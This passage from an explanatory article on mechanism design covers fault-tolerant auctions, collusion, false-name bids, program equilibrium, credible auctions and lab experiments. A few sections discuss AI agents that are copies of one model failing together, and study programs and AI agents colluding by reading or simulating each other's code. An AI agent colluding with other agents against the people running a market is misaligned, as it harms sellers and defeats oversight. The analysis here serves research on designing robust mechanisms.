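must hold for every participant *i*, every alternative action of theirs, every possible group *M* and anything that group might do. If *k* is zero, this is an ordinary equilibrium. If *k* is *n* − 1, every recommended action is a dominant strategy.

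This protects only the participants' choices, so Eliaz also requires that the outcome still be one the designer wanted after any *k* people depart from their recommendations. A second-price auction fails this test because a single overbidder like Ben can win the object instead of the person who values it most.

One of Eliaz's mechanisms meets both requirements. Suppose a housing association wants to give a flat to whichever of five neighbours values it most, but only the neighbours know who that is. Each would most like to get the flat themselves, would next prefer it to go to the neighbour who values it most, and would rather it stayed empty than went to anyone else. The association allows for one faulty neighbour and asks everyone to name a recipient. If at least four name the same person, that person gets the flat. If exactly three do, their candidate still gets it, unless the other two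 agree on somebody other than themselves. In most other cases the association keeps the flat.

Suppose Ana values the flat most and everyone is supposed to name her. If Ben misunderstands and names himself, she still has four votes. If he names Cleo instead, Dan could get Cleo the flat by joining him, but Dan prefers Ana to have it. Two dissenters can also change the result when the neighbours settle on the wrong person. If all five planned to name Cleo, Dan would have to consider that one neighbour might name Ana by mistake, in which case he would want to name her too. Everyone naming Cleo is therefore not a fault-tolerant equilibrium.

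However, it is still an ordinary equilibrium. If Dan is sure nobody will err, he sees no point in dissenting alone, and the flat goes to Cleo. Eliaz admits this weakness and also notes that a mechanism built for *k* faulty participants may fail when the limit is smaller than *k*.

His general theorem covers any goal that meets two conditions. First, the designer must find an outcome acceptable if all but one of the participants rank it top. The second condition, *k*-monotonicity, applies when a change in preferences makes an outcome unacceptable. It requires an alternative that at least *k* + 1 people had liked no better than that outcome and that at least one of them now prefers. A group large enough to include somebody reliable can then challenge a false consensus. The goal of choosing a dictator's favourite outcome fails *k*-monotonicity for any *k* above zero, since the dictator may be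 the faulty one.

The theorem also requires at least three participants and *k* < *n*/2 − 1. Tolerating one faulty participant therefore requires at least five people, and a group of 100 can tolerate up to 48. Beyond that limit, the faulty participants and one reliable person could together make up half the group or more.

Eliaz makes no assumption about why people deviate. They may be confused or malicious, or they may want something the mechanism doesn't offer. His example of the last is an Israeli election between Ehud Barak and Ariel Sharon, in which many Arab citizens preferred Barak but stayed home to punish him.

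The larger restriction is that participants must know each other's preferences. The association can correct Ben's mistake because four other people know the right answer. In the room allocation, only Ana knows that she wanted the corner room, so nobody else can correct her report. Doghmi and Ziad's *Fault Tolerant Bayesian Implementation in Exchange Economies* extends the approach to participants with incomplete information, but it assumes non-exclusive information, meaning that the others can together supply whatever one person fails to report. Bidders' private values and students' private rankings usually don't meet that assumption.

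Eliaz's all-purpose mechanism is also awkward to run. Each participant reports everyone's preferences and a whole number, and if the reports differ too much, whoever named the largest number picks the outcome. *Direct Implementation* studies a simpler mechanism for people who dislike telling lies that gain them nothing. With at least five such people, the only fault-tolerant equilibrium is the one in which everyone tells the truth.

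### Groups that collude and a mediator nobody needs to trust

Reliable participants in Eliaz's model act alone. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) also allows for people who deviate together. An equilibrium is *k*-resilient if no member of a group of up to *k* people can gain when the whole group deviates, and *t*-immune if nobody else loses when up to *t* people do anything they like. A (*k*, *t*)-robust equilibrium combines the two, so that colluders cannot gain whatever the *t* unpredictable people do. Honest choice in a serial dictatorship is not even 1-immune, because one person's mistake can hurt another, as Ana's misreading of the floor plan hurt Ben.

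People can behave unpredictably without being hostile. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, sharing had drawbacks and no obvious benefit for users. Almost 70 percent of users shared nothing, but the top one percent of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

Abraham and colleagues use these definitions to ask when a group can do without a trusted mediator, such as an auctioneer who collects sealed bids and computes the result. They find that private messages among the participants can replace the mediator whenever *n* > 3*k* + 3*t*. The designer doesn't need to know anyone's preferences or threaten to punish anyone.

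The number three comes from the way the group hides and recovers secrets. Suppose four people want to store the number 5 so that no single person can read or destroy it. They use a line that starts at 5 and rises by 2 at each step, and Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan receive the next four values, 7, 9, 11 and 13. Ana learns nothing about the secret from her 7 alone, because she doesn't know the slope. When they pool their values, Cleo lies and says 20. The other three values still fit one line, and no line through Cleo's point passes through more than one of the others, so the group can discard her value and recover the 5. With only three people, any two values would fit some line, so nobody could tell who was lying.

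In general, *k* + *t* people must not be able to read the secret, so recovering it has to take at least *k* + *t* + 1 correct values. Correcting up to *k* + *t* false values takes another 2(*k* + *t*), which makes 3*k* + 3*t* + 1 people in all. Participants can also calculate with these values without revealing the secrets they encode, so together they can compute whatever the mediator would have computed.

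Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, proved that smaller groups need extra help, including when two participants collude and one behaves unpredictably.

| What the group has besides private messages | Condition | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 10 |
| Known preferences and a credible punishment | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 8 |
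| A way to broadcast to everyone | *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | 7 |
| Cryptography | *n* > *k* + 3*t* | 6 |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | *n* > *k* + *t* | 4 |

In the last three rows, a participant might still gain a very small amount by deviating. All these results assume that messages arrive on schedule. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, nobody can tell a silent participant from a slow one. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) shows that the requirement then rises to *n* > 4*k* + 4*t*, or 13 people here.

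Replacing the mediator doesn't make a fragile procedure robust, because the theorem assumes an equilibrium that was already robust with the mediator. Ten bidders who run a second-price auction by private message don't need to trust an auctioneer, but Ben can still take the object from Ana by overbidding.

Wong, Levy and colleagues, in *Regret-freedom isn't free*, object that (*k*, *t*)-robustness is too strict when sending messages takes any effort or resources. Suppose Ana sends Ben a message, but his computer was dead all along. She would have done better not to send it, so sending it was not her best action in every case, as (*k*, *t*)-robustness would require. They prove that nobody communicates in any (*k*, *t*)-robust equilibrium in such settings. They compare the requirement to insisting that car insurance prove worthwhile whether or not anyone steals the car. They suggest assuming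 instead that people prepare for the worst case, or that they assign probabilities to different faults.

### Byzantine, altruistic and rational participants

Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may fail in any way, including maliciously. Older theories of fault tolerance treated every departure from the program as such a failure and assumed that the number of failures was limited. That assumption breaks down when each computer has a different owner, because every owner may have a reason to cheat. Models with only selfish owners, however, can be upset by one broken machine.

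*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes three types of participant. Altruistic participants follow the program even when doing so is against their interests, rational ones deviate whenever they benefit, and Byzantine ones may do anything for any reason. Aiyer and colleagues used this model to build a service whose members store backups of each other's files. The service works without altruists and with any number of rational members, provided that at most (*n* − 2)/3 of its *n* members are Byzantine, counting rational members who collude as Byzantine. The limit is 9 Byzantine members in a group of 30 co-workers and 166 in a dormitory of 500 students.

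The service gives rational members reasons to follow the rules. If Ben signs a promise to keep Ana's file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages prove that he broke his promise. Silence is harder to judge, because Ana could be lying when she complains that Ben never answered. Members therefore refuse service to those who don't answer them and impose extra work on those who answer late. When a member can choose between a helpful message and an unhelpful one, the designers made both take the same effort, so that members save nothing by sending the unhelpful one.

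Rational members are also assumed to expect the maximum number of Byzantine members and the most damaging behavior from them. Wong and colleagues later recommended this worst-case attitude.

### The price of malice

A designer who knows the maximum number of malicious participants still needs a way to measure how much damage they can do. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) introduced the price of malice for this purpose. It is the total cost to the selfish participants in the worst equilibrium with malicious participants present, divided by the total cost in the worst equilibrium without them.

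The analysis uses a game about computer viruses. Each owner of a computer in a grid can install protection at a cost of 1. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads through all connected unprotected computers, and their owners each lose *L*. The malicious owners claim to have installed protection but haven't.

*On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems* (Schmid, 2007) suggests a grid of computers in which every second column is protected. In a 100 by 100 grid with *L* = 100, each unprotected column contains 100 computers, so the virus has a one percent chance of starting there, and every owner in it expects to lose 1. Protection also costs 1, so no owner has a reason to change. Together, the 10,000 owners expect to pay 10,000.

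If four owners are malicious, one in each of four neighbouring protected columns, their computers connect five unprotected columns into a cluster of 504. The virus now has a 5.04 percent chance of starting in the cluster, so each of the 500 honest owners there expects to lose 5.04 instead of 1. The honest owners' total cost rises by 20 percent, to about 12,000. Nine malicious owners arranged in the same way raise it to about 19,000. *A Review of The Price of Malice and the Price of Anarchy* (Dabrowski, 2006) gives the general result for *b* malicious owners and *s* unsuspecting selfish owners. As long as *b* is below *L*/2 − 1, the price of malice grows in proportion to 1 + *b*²/*L* + *b*³/(*sL*).

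The price can fall below 1 if the selfish owners know how many malicious ones there are and prepare for the worst. Selfish owners otherwise install too little protection because they ignore the benefit to their neighbours, and fear partly corrects this by leading them to install more. Dabrowski cautions that the result comes from a single game and that the analysis uses different equilibria for informed and uninformed owners.

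*Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) shows that a designer who controls a network's connections can choose them to remove all the inefficiency that comes from letting owners decide on their own protection, even when some owners are Byzantine.

### Unknown beliefs and shallow reasoning

Robust mechanism design, which Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed in the 2000s, is the search for rules that work whatever the participants believe about each other. The usual calculation of Erika and Peter's best prices for the piano, by contrast, assumes that the designer knows what each believes about the other's value. When people know what each outcome is worth to them, this search often leads back to strategy-proof rules. But the theory still assumes that everyone reasons perfectly, so a rule that is robust in this sense may not tolerate even one faulty participant.

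Researchers in a related Russian tradition, the theory of active systems, have long judged rules by their worst case. According to Novikov, its founders represented what the designer doesn't know as a set of possibilities, without assigning probabilities to them, and judged a rule by how it performed in the least favourable one.

Level-*k* theory instead assumes that people reason only a few steps ahead of each other. (This *k* is unrelated to the number of faulty participants.) A level-0 person names their true value or a random number, a level-1 person responds as well as possible to level-0 people, and a level-2 person does the same to level-1 people.

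How deeply people reason can change which rule is best. Suppose Erika and Peter split the difference between their prices for a piano, and their values are spread evenly between zero and one. If both are at level 1, Peter offers two-thirds of his value and Erika asks for a third plus two-thirds of hers. They then trade only if the piano is worth at least 0.5 more to Peter than to Erika, which yields half of the possible gains. A posted price of 0.5 yields 75 percent whatever their level, so a designer who expects level-1 traders should post a price. But if both traders are at level 2, splitting the difference yields about 90 percent. The designer has to know roughly how deeply people reason and what they think an unsophisticated person would do.

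### Many copies of one AI model

These approaches differ most in how many people they allow to go wrong. Eliaz's theorem allows just under half, and the backup service just under a third. Level-*k* design lets everyone fall short of equilibrium, but only in a way the designer can predict. Strategy-proofness needs no limit, but it protects only people's choices.

AI agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake at once. The theorems allow faulty participants to do anything, including fail together, and Aiyer and colleagues explicitly assume an adversary who can coordinate all the Byzantine members. But a shared error can make more participants faulty than the theorems tolerate.

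Suppose each of the 30 co-workers in the backup service relies on an AI agent that goes wrong five percent of the time. If the agents fail independently, the chance that more than nine are faulty at once is about one in a million. If twelve of them are copies of one model and always fail together, the chance rises to at least one in twenty.

Aiyer and colleagues justify their limit by having a trusted authority admit members and tie each identity to a real person. This stops one person from joining under many names, but thirty people can still use the same model. The authority would also have to check which model each member uses and allow at most nine of the thirty agents to use the same one. A cap of nine would still be too high if two models could fail at the same time.

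A shared error sometimes does less harm than an isolated one. If all three bidders in the second-price auction bid 20 percent too much, Ana bids 12, Ben 8.40 and Cleo 4.80. Ana still wins, but she pays 8.40 instead of 7, so her gain falls from 3 to 1.60. When only Ben overbid, at 12, Ana lost the auction and gained nothing.

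## Theory: what capable participants can do to a strategy-proof rule

Strategy-proofness guarantees that one participant, acting under one name, cannot gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. The guarantee doesn't cover two bidders who plan together or one bidder who poses as two, and it fails when one person's choice affects another's. It also depends on the organiser following the rules. People who exploit these gaps are not confused, and most need to understand the rule very well.

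### Bidders who agree in advance

Ana, Ben and Cleo now value an object at 10, 8 and 3. If all bid honestly in a second-price auction, Ana wins, pays 8 and gains 2. If Ben agrees to bid nothing, Ana pays only Cleo's bid of 3 and gains 7. She can give Ben half of the extra 5, which leaves both better off and the seller 5 worse off.

Ben has no reason to break the agreement. Ana still bids her full 10, so he could win only by paying 10 for something worth 8 to him. In a sealed tender where the winner pays their own bid, Ana would have to bid just over 3 to profit from the deal, and Ben could then take the object by bidding 4. The second-price rule therefore makes collusion safer, as well as honest bidding. But the deal lowers the price only if the partners are the two highest bidders. If Ana colludes with Cleo instead, Ben's bid keeps the price at 8.

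*Bidder collusion* (2006) calls collusive agreements between bidders "probably the most serious practical threat to revenue". A seller with several items can also manipulate prices without an agreement. For example, the owner of several television stations can withhold one to raise the price of the others.

A rule is group strategy-proof if no group can misreport in a way that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) uses this definition. The second-price auction fails this test even if the bidders don't pay each other, because Ben gets nothing whether he bids 8 or 0, and bidding 0 saves Ana 5. It does pass a weaker test, which obviously strategy-proof mechanisms also pass, that no group can misreport in a way that makes every member better off. Only one member can win the object,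 so they cannot all gain. Neither test covers payments between members, so even in a clock auction, Ana can pay Ben to leave at the start.

The seller's simplest defence is a minimum price. If the seller refuses to accept less than 7, the deal with Ben saves Ana only 1. But the object then goes unsold when nobody values it at 7 or more, even if somebody would have paid 6.

### One bidder under several names

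The second-price auction is the simplest case of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which can sell several different items at once and accepts bids on combinations. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner then pays for the loss that their presence causes the others. Write *x\** for the chosen allocation, *v* for reported values, and *A* for the highest total value the other bidders could have had if bidder *n* had stayed away. Bidder *n* pays

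$$p_n = A_n - \sum_{m \ne n} v_m(x^*)$$

When Ana wins a single object against Ben's bid of 8, she pays 8, because the others get nothing and could have had 8 without her.

Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give a short proof that honesty is a dominant strategy in VCG. A bidder's gain equals her true value for what she receives, plus the reported value of what the others receive, minus an amount her report cannot change. If she is honest, the auctioneer maximises the sum of the first two terms, so no misreport can increase her gain. They also prove that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism among those that ask bidders to report their values that makes honesty dominant, always produces an efficient outcome and neither charges nor pays losing bidders.

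Ana now offers 10 for a pair of items and nothing for either alone. Ben values each item at 4 and the pair at 8. If both are honest, Ana wins and pays 8. But Ben can enter under two names, one bidding 9 for the first item and the other bidding 9 for the second. Their bids total 18, so they win. Without the first name, the pair would have gone to Ana, and the other bidders' reported value would have been 10. With it, that value is 9. The first name therefore pays the difference, 1, and so does the second. Ben pays 2 for a pair worth 8 to him, and Ana loses it although she values it more.

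These are false-name bids, which an existing participant makes under an extra identity. Two real people could use the same trick. If Ben and Cleo each want one item and value it at 4, they lose by bidding honestly, but by both bidding 10 they each win an item and pay nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom illustrate this with spectrum licences worth billions of dollars.

The trick is risky for a bidder who doesn't know the other bids. If Ana had offered 17, Ben would still have won under both names, but he would have paid 8 under each.

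A rule is false-name-proof if reporting one's true values under a single name is a dominant strategy. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for combinations of items is both false-name-proof and Pareto-efficient. Ben's numbers are enough to follow the proof, which starts by supposing that such a rule exists.

First, suppose Ana offers 10 for the pair, Ben values the first item at 9, and Cleo values the second at 9. An efficient rule must give the items to Ben and Cleo. If Ben's item were worth only slightly more than 1 to him, he would still have to win, and the rule could not charge him more than that value, or he would stay away. So when his value is 9, the rule cannot charge him more than about 1, because he could claim the lower value. The same holds for Cleo.

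Now suppose Cleo does not bid, and Ben values each item at 9 and the pair at 18. He could pose as the two bidders in the first case, so the rule cannot charge him more than about 2.

Finally, suppose Ben values the pair at only 8. An efficient rule gives it to Ana. But Ben could report 18 under his own name and get the pair for about 2, so reporting honestly is not his best choice, and the rule cannot exist.

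Protecting against false names therefore means giving up some efficiency. One protected rule sells the pair as a single object in a second-price auction. If Ben wants only the first item and Cleo only the second, each at 9, the pair goes to Ana, who values it at 10, although Ben and Cleo would have got a total value of 18 from the two items. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a general limit. Under reasonable conditions, a false-name-proof auction of *m* items can guarantee at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible total value, which is two thirds for two items and one fifth for nine.

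A seller can keep the VCG auction if the items are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes anyone want another item less. Ana breaks this condition because she wants both items or neither. If she would pay 5 for either and 10 for both, each of Ben's names would have to pay 5, and he would spend 10 on items worth 8 to him. Ausubel and Milgrom show that substitutes also remove the losers' joint trick, but that a single bidder like Ana can bring both problems back. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives a condition on Ben's rivals alone. He cannot gain from false names if each further item adds less to the total value they could jointly get. It isn't enough for this to hold for each rival separately.

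Winners can collude even when the items are substitutes. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, one bidder values two items at 10 and 9, the other values them at 9 and 10, and both value the pair at 18. If both bid honestly, each gets their favourite and pays 8. If both claim to want only their favourite, they get the same items and pay nothing, so the seller bears the whole loss. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) finds that collusion seriously reduces the total value created in a VCG auction only when the coalition is large, but collusion can reduce the seller's revenue even when total value is unchanged, as in this example.

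Conversely, a rule can prevent groups from gaining by lying and still be vulnerable to false names. If a seller posts a price and draws lots among everyone willing to pay it, no group can gain by lying about what its members would pay, but a buyer who also enters under a second name gets a second chance to win.

Organisers can also make names expensive to register. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) considers a reward of 10 shared equally among all registered names, where each name costs 0.10. If others have registered three names, a participant nets 2.40 with one name and 3.80 with two. The best choice is fourteen names, which net about 6.84. To make a second name unprofitable, the organiser would have to charge 1.50 per name, and honest participants would then pay 1.50 for a share worth 2.50.

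False names also make collusion harder. If Ana pays people not to bid, strangers can invent bidders and demand a share. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that no group of colluders in a second-price auction can be both efficient and safe from such claims. Colluders can protect themselves by shrinking the total payout as more people ask for a share, but this wastes part of their gains.

### Contracts and programs that react to each other

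Ana's honest bid is dominant because she can treat the other bids as fixed. She can't if Ben commits in advance to a bid that depends on hers.

In the earlier example, a single object is worth 10 to Ana, 8 to Ben and 3 to Cleo. Before the auction, Ben publishes a contract that binds him to pay Ana 1 and bid 8 if she commits to bidding nothing, and to bid 100 otherwise. Without the contract, Ana could ignore the threat, since carrying it out would force Ben to pay 10 for an object worth 8 to him. With the contract, she gets nothing if she bids honestly and 1 if she gives in. Ben then wins at a price of 3, set by Cleo's bid, and gains 4 after paying Ana.

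A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, that moves money automatically and that its creator cannot stop once it is running. Users can therefore bind themselves to plans that no court would enforce, and can cover eventualities that ordinary contracts seldom cover in full. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows how users could use such contracts to manipulate the auctions in which they bid for space in the next block of transactions. One user's contract secures that user a place at almost no cost and forces all or most of the others into a lottery for the remaining space. The attack works if the highest values are not too far above the middle ones. All users benefit, at the expense of the miners who collect the fees. Most blockchains use first-price auctions, which are not strategy-proof, but the attack also works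 on the fee rule of Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes other games in which such contracts help only one or a few participants.

Commitments can also make false names useful. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna give examples of games in which an extra identity is useless unless its owner can publicly commit it to a strategy.

A designer can look for rules whose equilibrium stays the same when all participants can use side contracts. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two published smart contracts for online purchases that do much the same job, and only one has this property. Under the other, a seller can use a side contract to force a buyer to reject goods that have arrived, and the buyer loses a deposit. Checking for this property is easy when there are two participants who see each other's moves, but for games in general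 it is so hard that no practical method is likely to exist.

Participants can achieve something similar without contracts if they act through programs that can read one another. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts with two programmers who each decide whether to share disk space. Both gain if both share, but each does better by not sharing, whatever the other does. Suppose each submits a program that shares only if the other program is identical to it. Both then share, and neither programmer can gain by submitting a different program, because the other program would then refuse to share. The paper proves that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each participant at least the payoff they could secure if all the others tried to minimize it.

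The same device works in auctions, at the seller's expense. Suppose two bidders value an object at 10 and submit programs that bid 0 if the other program is identical and 10 if it isn't. The bids tie at 0, a coin toss decides the winner, and each bidder expects to gain 5. If both bid honestly, they would gain nothing. A bidder who submits a different program faces a bid of 10 and so cannot profit.

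Programs that cooperate only if their text is identical stop cooperating if one of them contains an extra space. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that cooperate only if they can find a short enough proof that the other will cooperate with them. Critch and colleagues had already proved that two such programs cooperate if the limit on the proof's length is high enough, even though each program's cooperation depends on the other's.

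*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) examines programs that simulate each other. Each program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. If that probability is five percent, the chain of simulations ends after twenty steps on average. With three participants, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the simulations may never end.

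Hiding the programs from each other would hinder collusion, but it would equally hinder the programmers who want to share disk space. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program learns about its opponent in a social dilemma that represents collusion between AI agents. Greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged as successful programs became more common over time.

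### Two copies of one decision procedure

Two bidders might both bid 0 even if neither can see the other's program. Suppose Ana and Ben are copies of the same decision procedure, and each knows that the other is a copy. Each values an object at 10, and they can bid only 0 or 10 for it in a second-price auction, with ties broken by a coin toss. Ana's expected gains are as follows.

| | Ben bids 0 | Ben bids 10 |
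|---|---|---|
| Ana bids 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Ana bids 10 | 10 | 0 |

A causal decision theorist judges an act by its effects, and Ana's bid has no effect on Ben's. If he bids 0, she gains 10 by bidding 10 and expects only 5 by bidding 0. If he bids 10, she gets nothing either way. So she should bid 10. Two copies who bid 0 do better than two who bid 10, but Ana controls only her own bid. Bidding 0 would give her evidence that Ben is bidding 0 too, without causing him to do so. If both bid 10 and gain nothing, neither could have done better by bidding less.

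An evidential decision theorist judges an act by what one should expect if one performs it. If Ana bids 0, she should expect Ben to bid 0 too, which is worth 5 to her. If she bids 10, she should expect him to bid 10, which is worth nothing. The gain of 10 in the table requires two copies to choose differently in the same situation. That will not happen, so Ana has no reason to give it weight. Some philosophers reach the same answer by arguing that Ana is choosing what the shared procedure does, and that a procedure that bids 0 in both places does better.

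The disagreement is about whether Ben's bid would have been different if Ana's had been. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) says its theory differs from Tennenholtz's on this point. His programs check whether they are in fact identical and punish any difference, but nothing guarantees that they would still have been identical if one player had chosen otherwise. The 2017 theory assumes that players can predict each other in every possible case, including those that don't arise.

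If the copies are imperfect, the evidential answer depends on the probability *q* that Ben's bid matches Ana's. She expects 5*q* from bidding 0 and 10(1 − *q*) from bidding 10, so she prefers 0 when *q* is above two thirds. The causal answer is to bid 10 whatever *q* is.

An auction designer needs to know how the bidders reason, not whose reasoning is right. The proof that honesty is dominant holds Ben's bid fixed while Ana's varies, and an evidential reasoner rejects that comparison when Ben is her copy. One remedy is to recruit bidders who decide in some other way, if the designer can find them. If Cleo joins and bids 8, the copies must outbid her to win, and each can expect to gain at most 1 instead of 5.

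### An auctioneer who cheats

The winner of a sealed second-price auction cannot tell whether the auctioneer has invented the runner-up's bid. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction credible if the auctioneer has no reason to break the rules in ways that leave every bidder with an innocent explanation for what they saw. They assume that the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately. One of their motivating cases is a trade newsletter's report that online advertising auctioneers raised minimum prices after the bids had come in.

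The theorem that no revenue-maximising auction can be sealed, strategy-proof and credible at once assumes that bidders' values are private, independent and drawn from the same distribution, and that only winners pay. Each standard format has two of the three properties when its minimum price is set to maximise revenue.

| Format | Sealed | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | yes | no | yes |
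| Second-price auction | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending auction | no | yes | yes |

For honest bidding to be Ana's dominant strategy, her payment must depend on other people's bids. In a sealed auction, the auctioneer sees all of those bids before naming the price and can misstate them. In a first-price auction, Ana pays her own bid if she wins, so the auctioneer can't change her price by misstating the other bids.

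An ascending auction can deter the auctioneer from inventing bids because the auctioneer doesn't know how high Ana will go. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 12, and Ben, the last rival, drops out at 8. The auctioneer could sell to Ana for 8 or invent another bidder and raise the price to 9. Ana's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 8 and 12, so there is a one in four chance that she leaves and the sale is lost. The invented bid therefore brings in 6.75 on average, less than the certain 8. At prices below 6, an invented bid would raise the average revenue, so the auction has to start at the best minimum price, which here is 6.

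Akbarpour and Li assume the seller's costs are known. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if only the seller knows the cost of giving up the object, even the best first-price auction is no longer credible, but the ascending auction remains credible.

Its drawback is that it takes many rounds, and some advertising auctions must finish within milliseconds. Sealed auctions also attract more small bidders, according to research on American timber sales that Akbarpour and Li cite. A seller could keep the second-price format and have everyone announce their bids publicly and simultaneously, so that the seller could not misstate them. But bidders would lose their privacy, and colluders could check whether Ben had kept his promise, whereas secrecy about who won can tempt members of a ring to cheat on one another.

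Cryptography can keep all the bids sealed until it is too late to change them. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) describes a procedure in which each bidder posts a deposit and a coded commitment, which fixes the bid without showing it. Once all commitments are in, the bidders reveal their bids, and a program on the blockchain picks the winner and the price. The auctioneer might still plant false bids of 9 and 11, wait for Ana to reveal her 10, and then reveal only the 9. But anyone who leaves a bid unrevealed loses the deposit, so planting a range of bids becomes expensive.

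According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), Ferreira and Weinberg proved that this design is credible, strategy-proof and revenue-maximising if the distribution of values meets a regularity condition. The design requires a second round, deposits that tie up money, and the assumption that the auctioneer cannot break the cryptography. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) relaxes the condition on values with auctions that have a bounded average number of rounds.

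A blockchain also adds an intermediary, the proposer, who decides which messages go into the next block and can take bribes to leave out a rival's bid. *Censorship Resistance in On-Chain Auctions* (2023) analyzes a second-price auction with two bidders and no minimum price, in which one bidder sees what the other has offered the proposer before deciding whether to pay a bribe. In equilibrium, the proposer collects all the revenue and the seller gets nothing.

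## Laboratory experiments with people in auctions and matching

In a laboratory auction, the experimenter sets the prize's value for each bidder. She might tell a subject that it is worth $37.50, and if the subject wins, she pays out that amount minus the auction price. If the subject only wants to earn money, any bid other than $37.50 in a second-price auction is a mistake that the experimenter can count and measure.

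### Overbidding in sealed auctions

Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987) compared sealed-bid second-price auctions with clock auctions. As Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch recount, people quickly found the dominant strategy when they bid against a clock, but in the sealed-bid auctions they kept bidding more than the prize was worth to them. Harstad later noted that most subjects in the 1987 sealed-bid data first bid below their values and became more aggressive within a few rounds.

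Experience corrects overbidding slowly because the mistake seldom costs anything. If Ben values a prize at 7 and bids 7.50, he loses money only in the rare rounds when the highest rival bid falls between 7 and 7.50, and then at most 0.50.

The 1987 comparison used only two groups of bidders in each format. Shengwu Li, who defined obvious strategy-proofness, repeated it with 18 groups of four students per format. After ten ordinary auctions, every group played ten more with a random surcharge of up to $3, a format that no one could have seen before. Li measured the gap between the second-highest bid, which sets the price, and the second-highest value.

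| Average error | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Ordinary auction, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With surcharge, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With surcharge, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

If everybody bid honestly, the winner of an ordinary auction would earn about $4, so the typical error in the sealed format was larger than that profit.

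Li also had the same students divide four cash prizes by serial dictatorship. The outcome differed from what honest play would have produced in 36 percent of games when students submitted ranked lists, but in only 7 percent when they took turns picking from the remaining prizes. The task was very easy, since all four players could see what each prize was worth in dollars. Yet 29 percent of the lists contained an error, most commonly putting the second-best prize first.

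### Which part of the clock helps

Li's explanation is that people fail at contingent reasoning, the case-by-case thinking that only the sealed auction requires. But a clock auction differs from a sealed one in several ways. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these differences by adding three formats to Li's two and running all five in Berlin, with about 70 people in each.

| Format | Bidders watch a clock | Bidders decide as the price rises | Bidders see rivals leave |
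|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | no | no | no |
| Sealed bids, then a blind replay | yes | no | no |
| Sealed bids, then a full replay | yes | no | yes |
| Blind clock auction | yes | yes | no |
| Ordinary clock auction | yes | yes | yes |

In the two replay formats, people submit sealed bids and then watch the price rise on a clock, with each bidder dropping out automatically at the price they wrote down. Bidders can't act once the clock starts, so in theory these auctions are the same as the plain sealed-bid one. Only the last two formats are obviously strategy-proof. If Li's explanation is right, the big improvement should come from letting people decide as the price rises.

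After the first three rounds, merely showing a clock accounted for about half of the reduction in errors between the sealed auction and the ordinary clock auction. Seeing rivals leave during live bidding accounted for almost 40 percent. Live bidding itself accounted for 12 percent, which could have been due to chance. Eventually, around 40 percent of bids in the plain sealed auction were overbids of more than one euro, compared with less than 20 percent in every other format.

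Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people don't look for a dominant strategy, so they miss it however obvious it is in theory and have to learn it from feedback. A rising clock leads people to start from a low bid and consider at each small step whether to go on. This makes them bid slightly too low, but they recognise underbidding as a mistake quickly and overbidding only slowly.

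Li's account fits the data better in the first round, before anyone has had feedback. Bids in that round differed from values by 12 to 15 euros on average in the three sealed formats and by 6 to 10 euros in the two live ones. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch suspect that people are familiar with rising auctions from elsewhere. They found no such early advantage for the live formats in the auctions with a surcharge, but their subjects had already played ten ordinary auctions by then.

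Feedback also cannot explain another of Li's results, in which 404 other students played the serial dictatorship only once, for prizes twelve times as large. With ranked lists, 40 percent of the games went wrong, compared with 8 percent when students took turns choosing. The Berlin experiment did not include this task. The case for obvious strategy-proofness therefore looks stronger for choosing in turn than for auctions. An auction site whose bidders cannot all attend at once could still try taking sealed bids and replaying them on a clock, but the replay starts after the bids are in, so it would help only people who return to bid again.

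### Ranking residencies and schools

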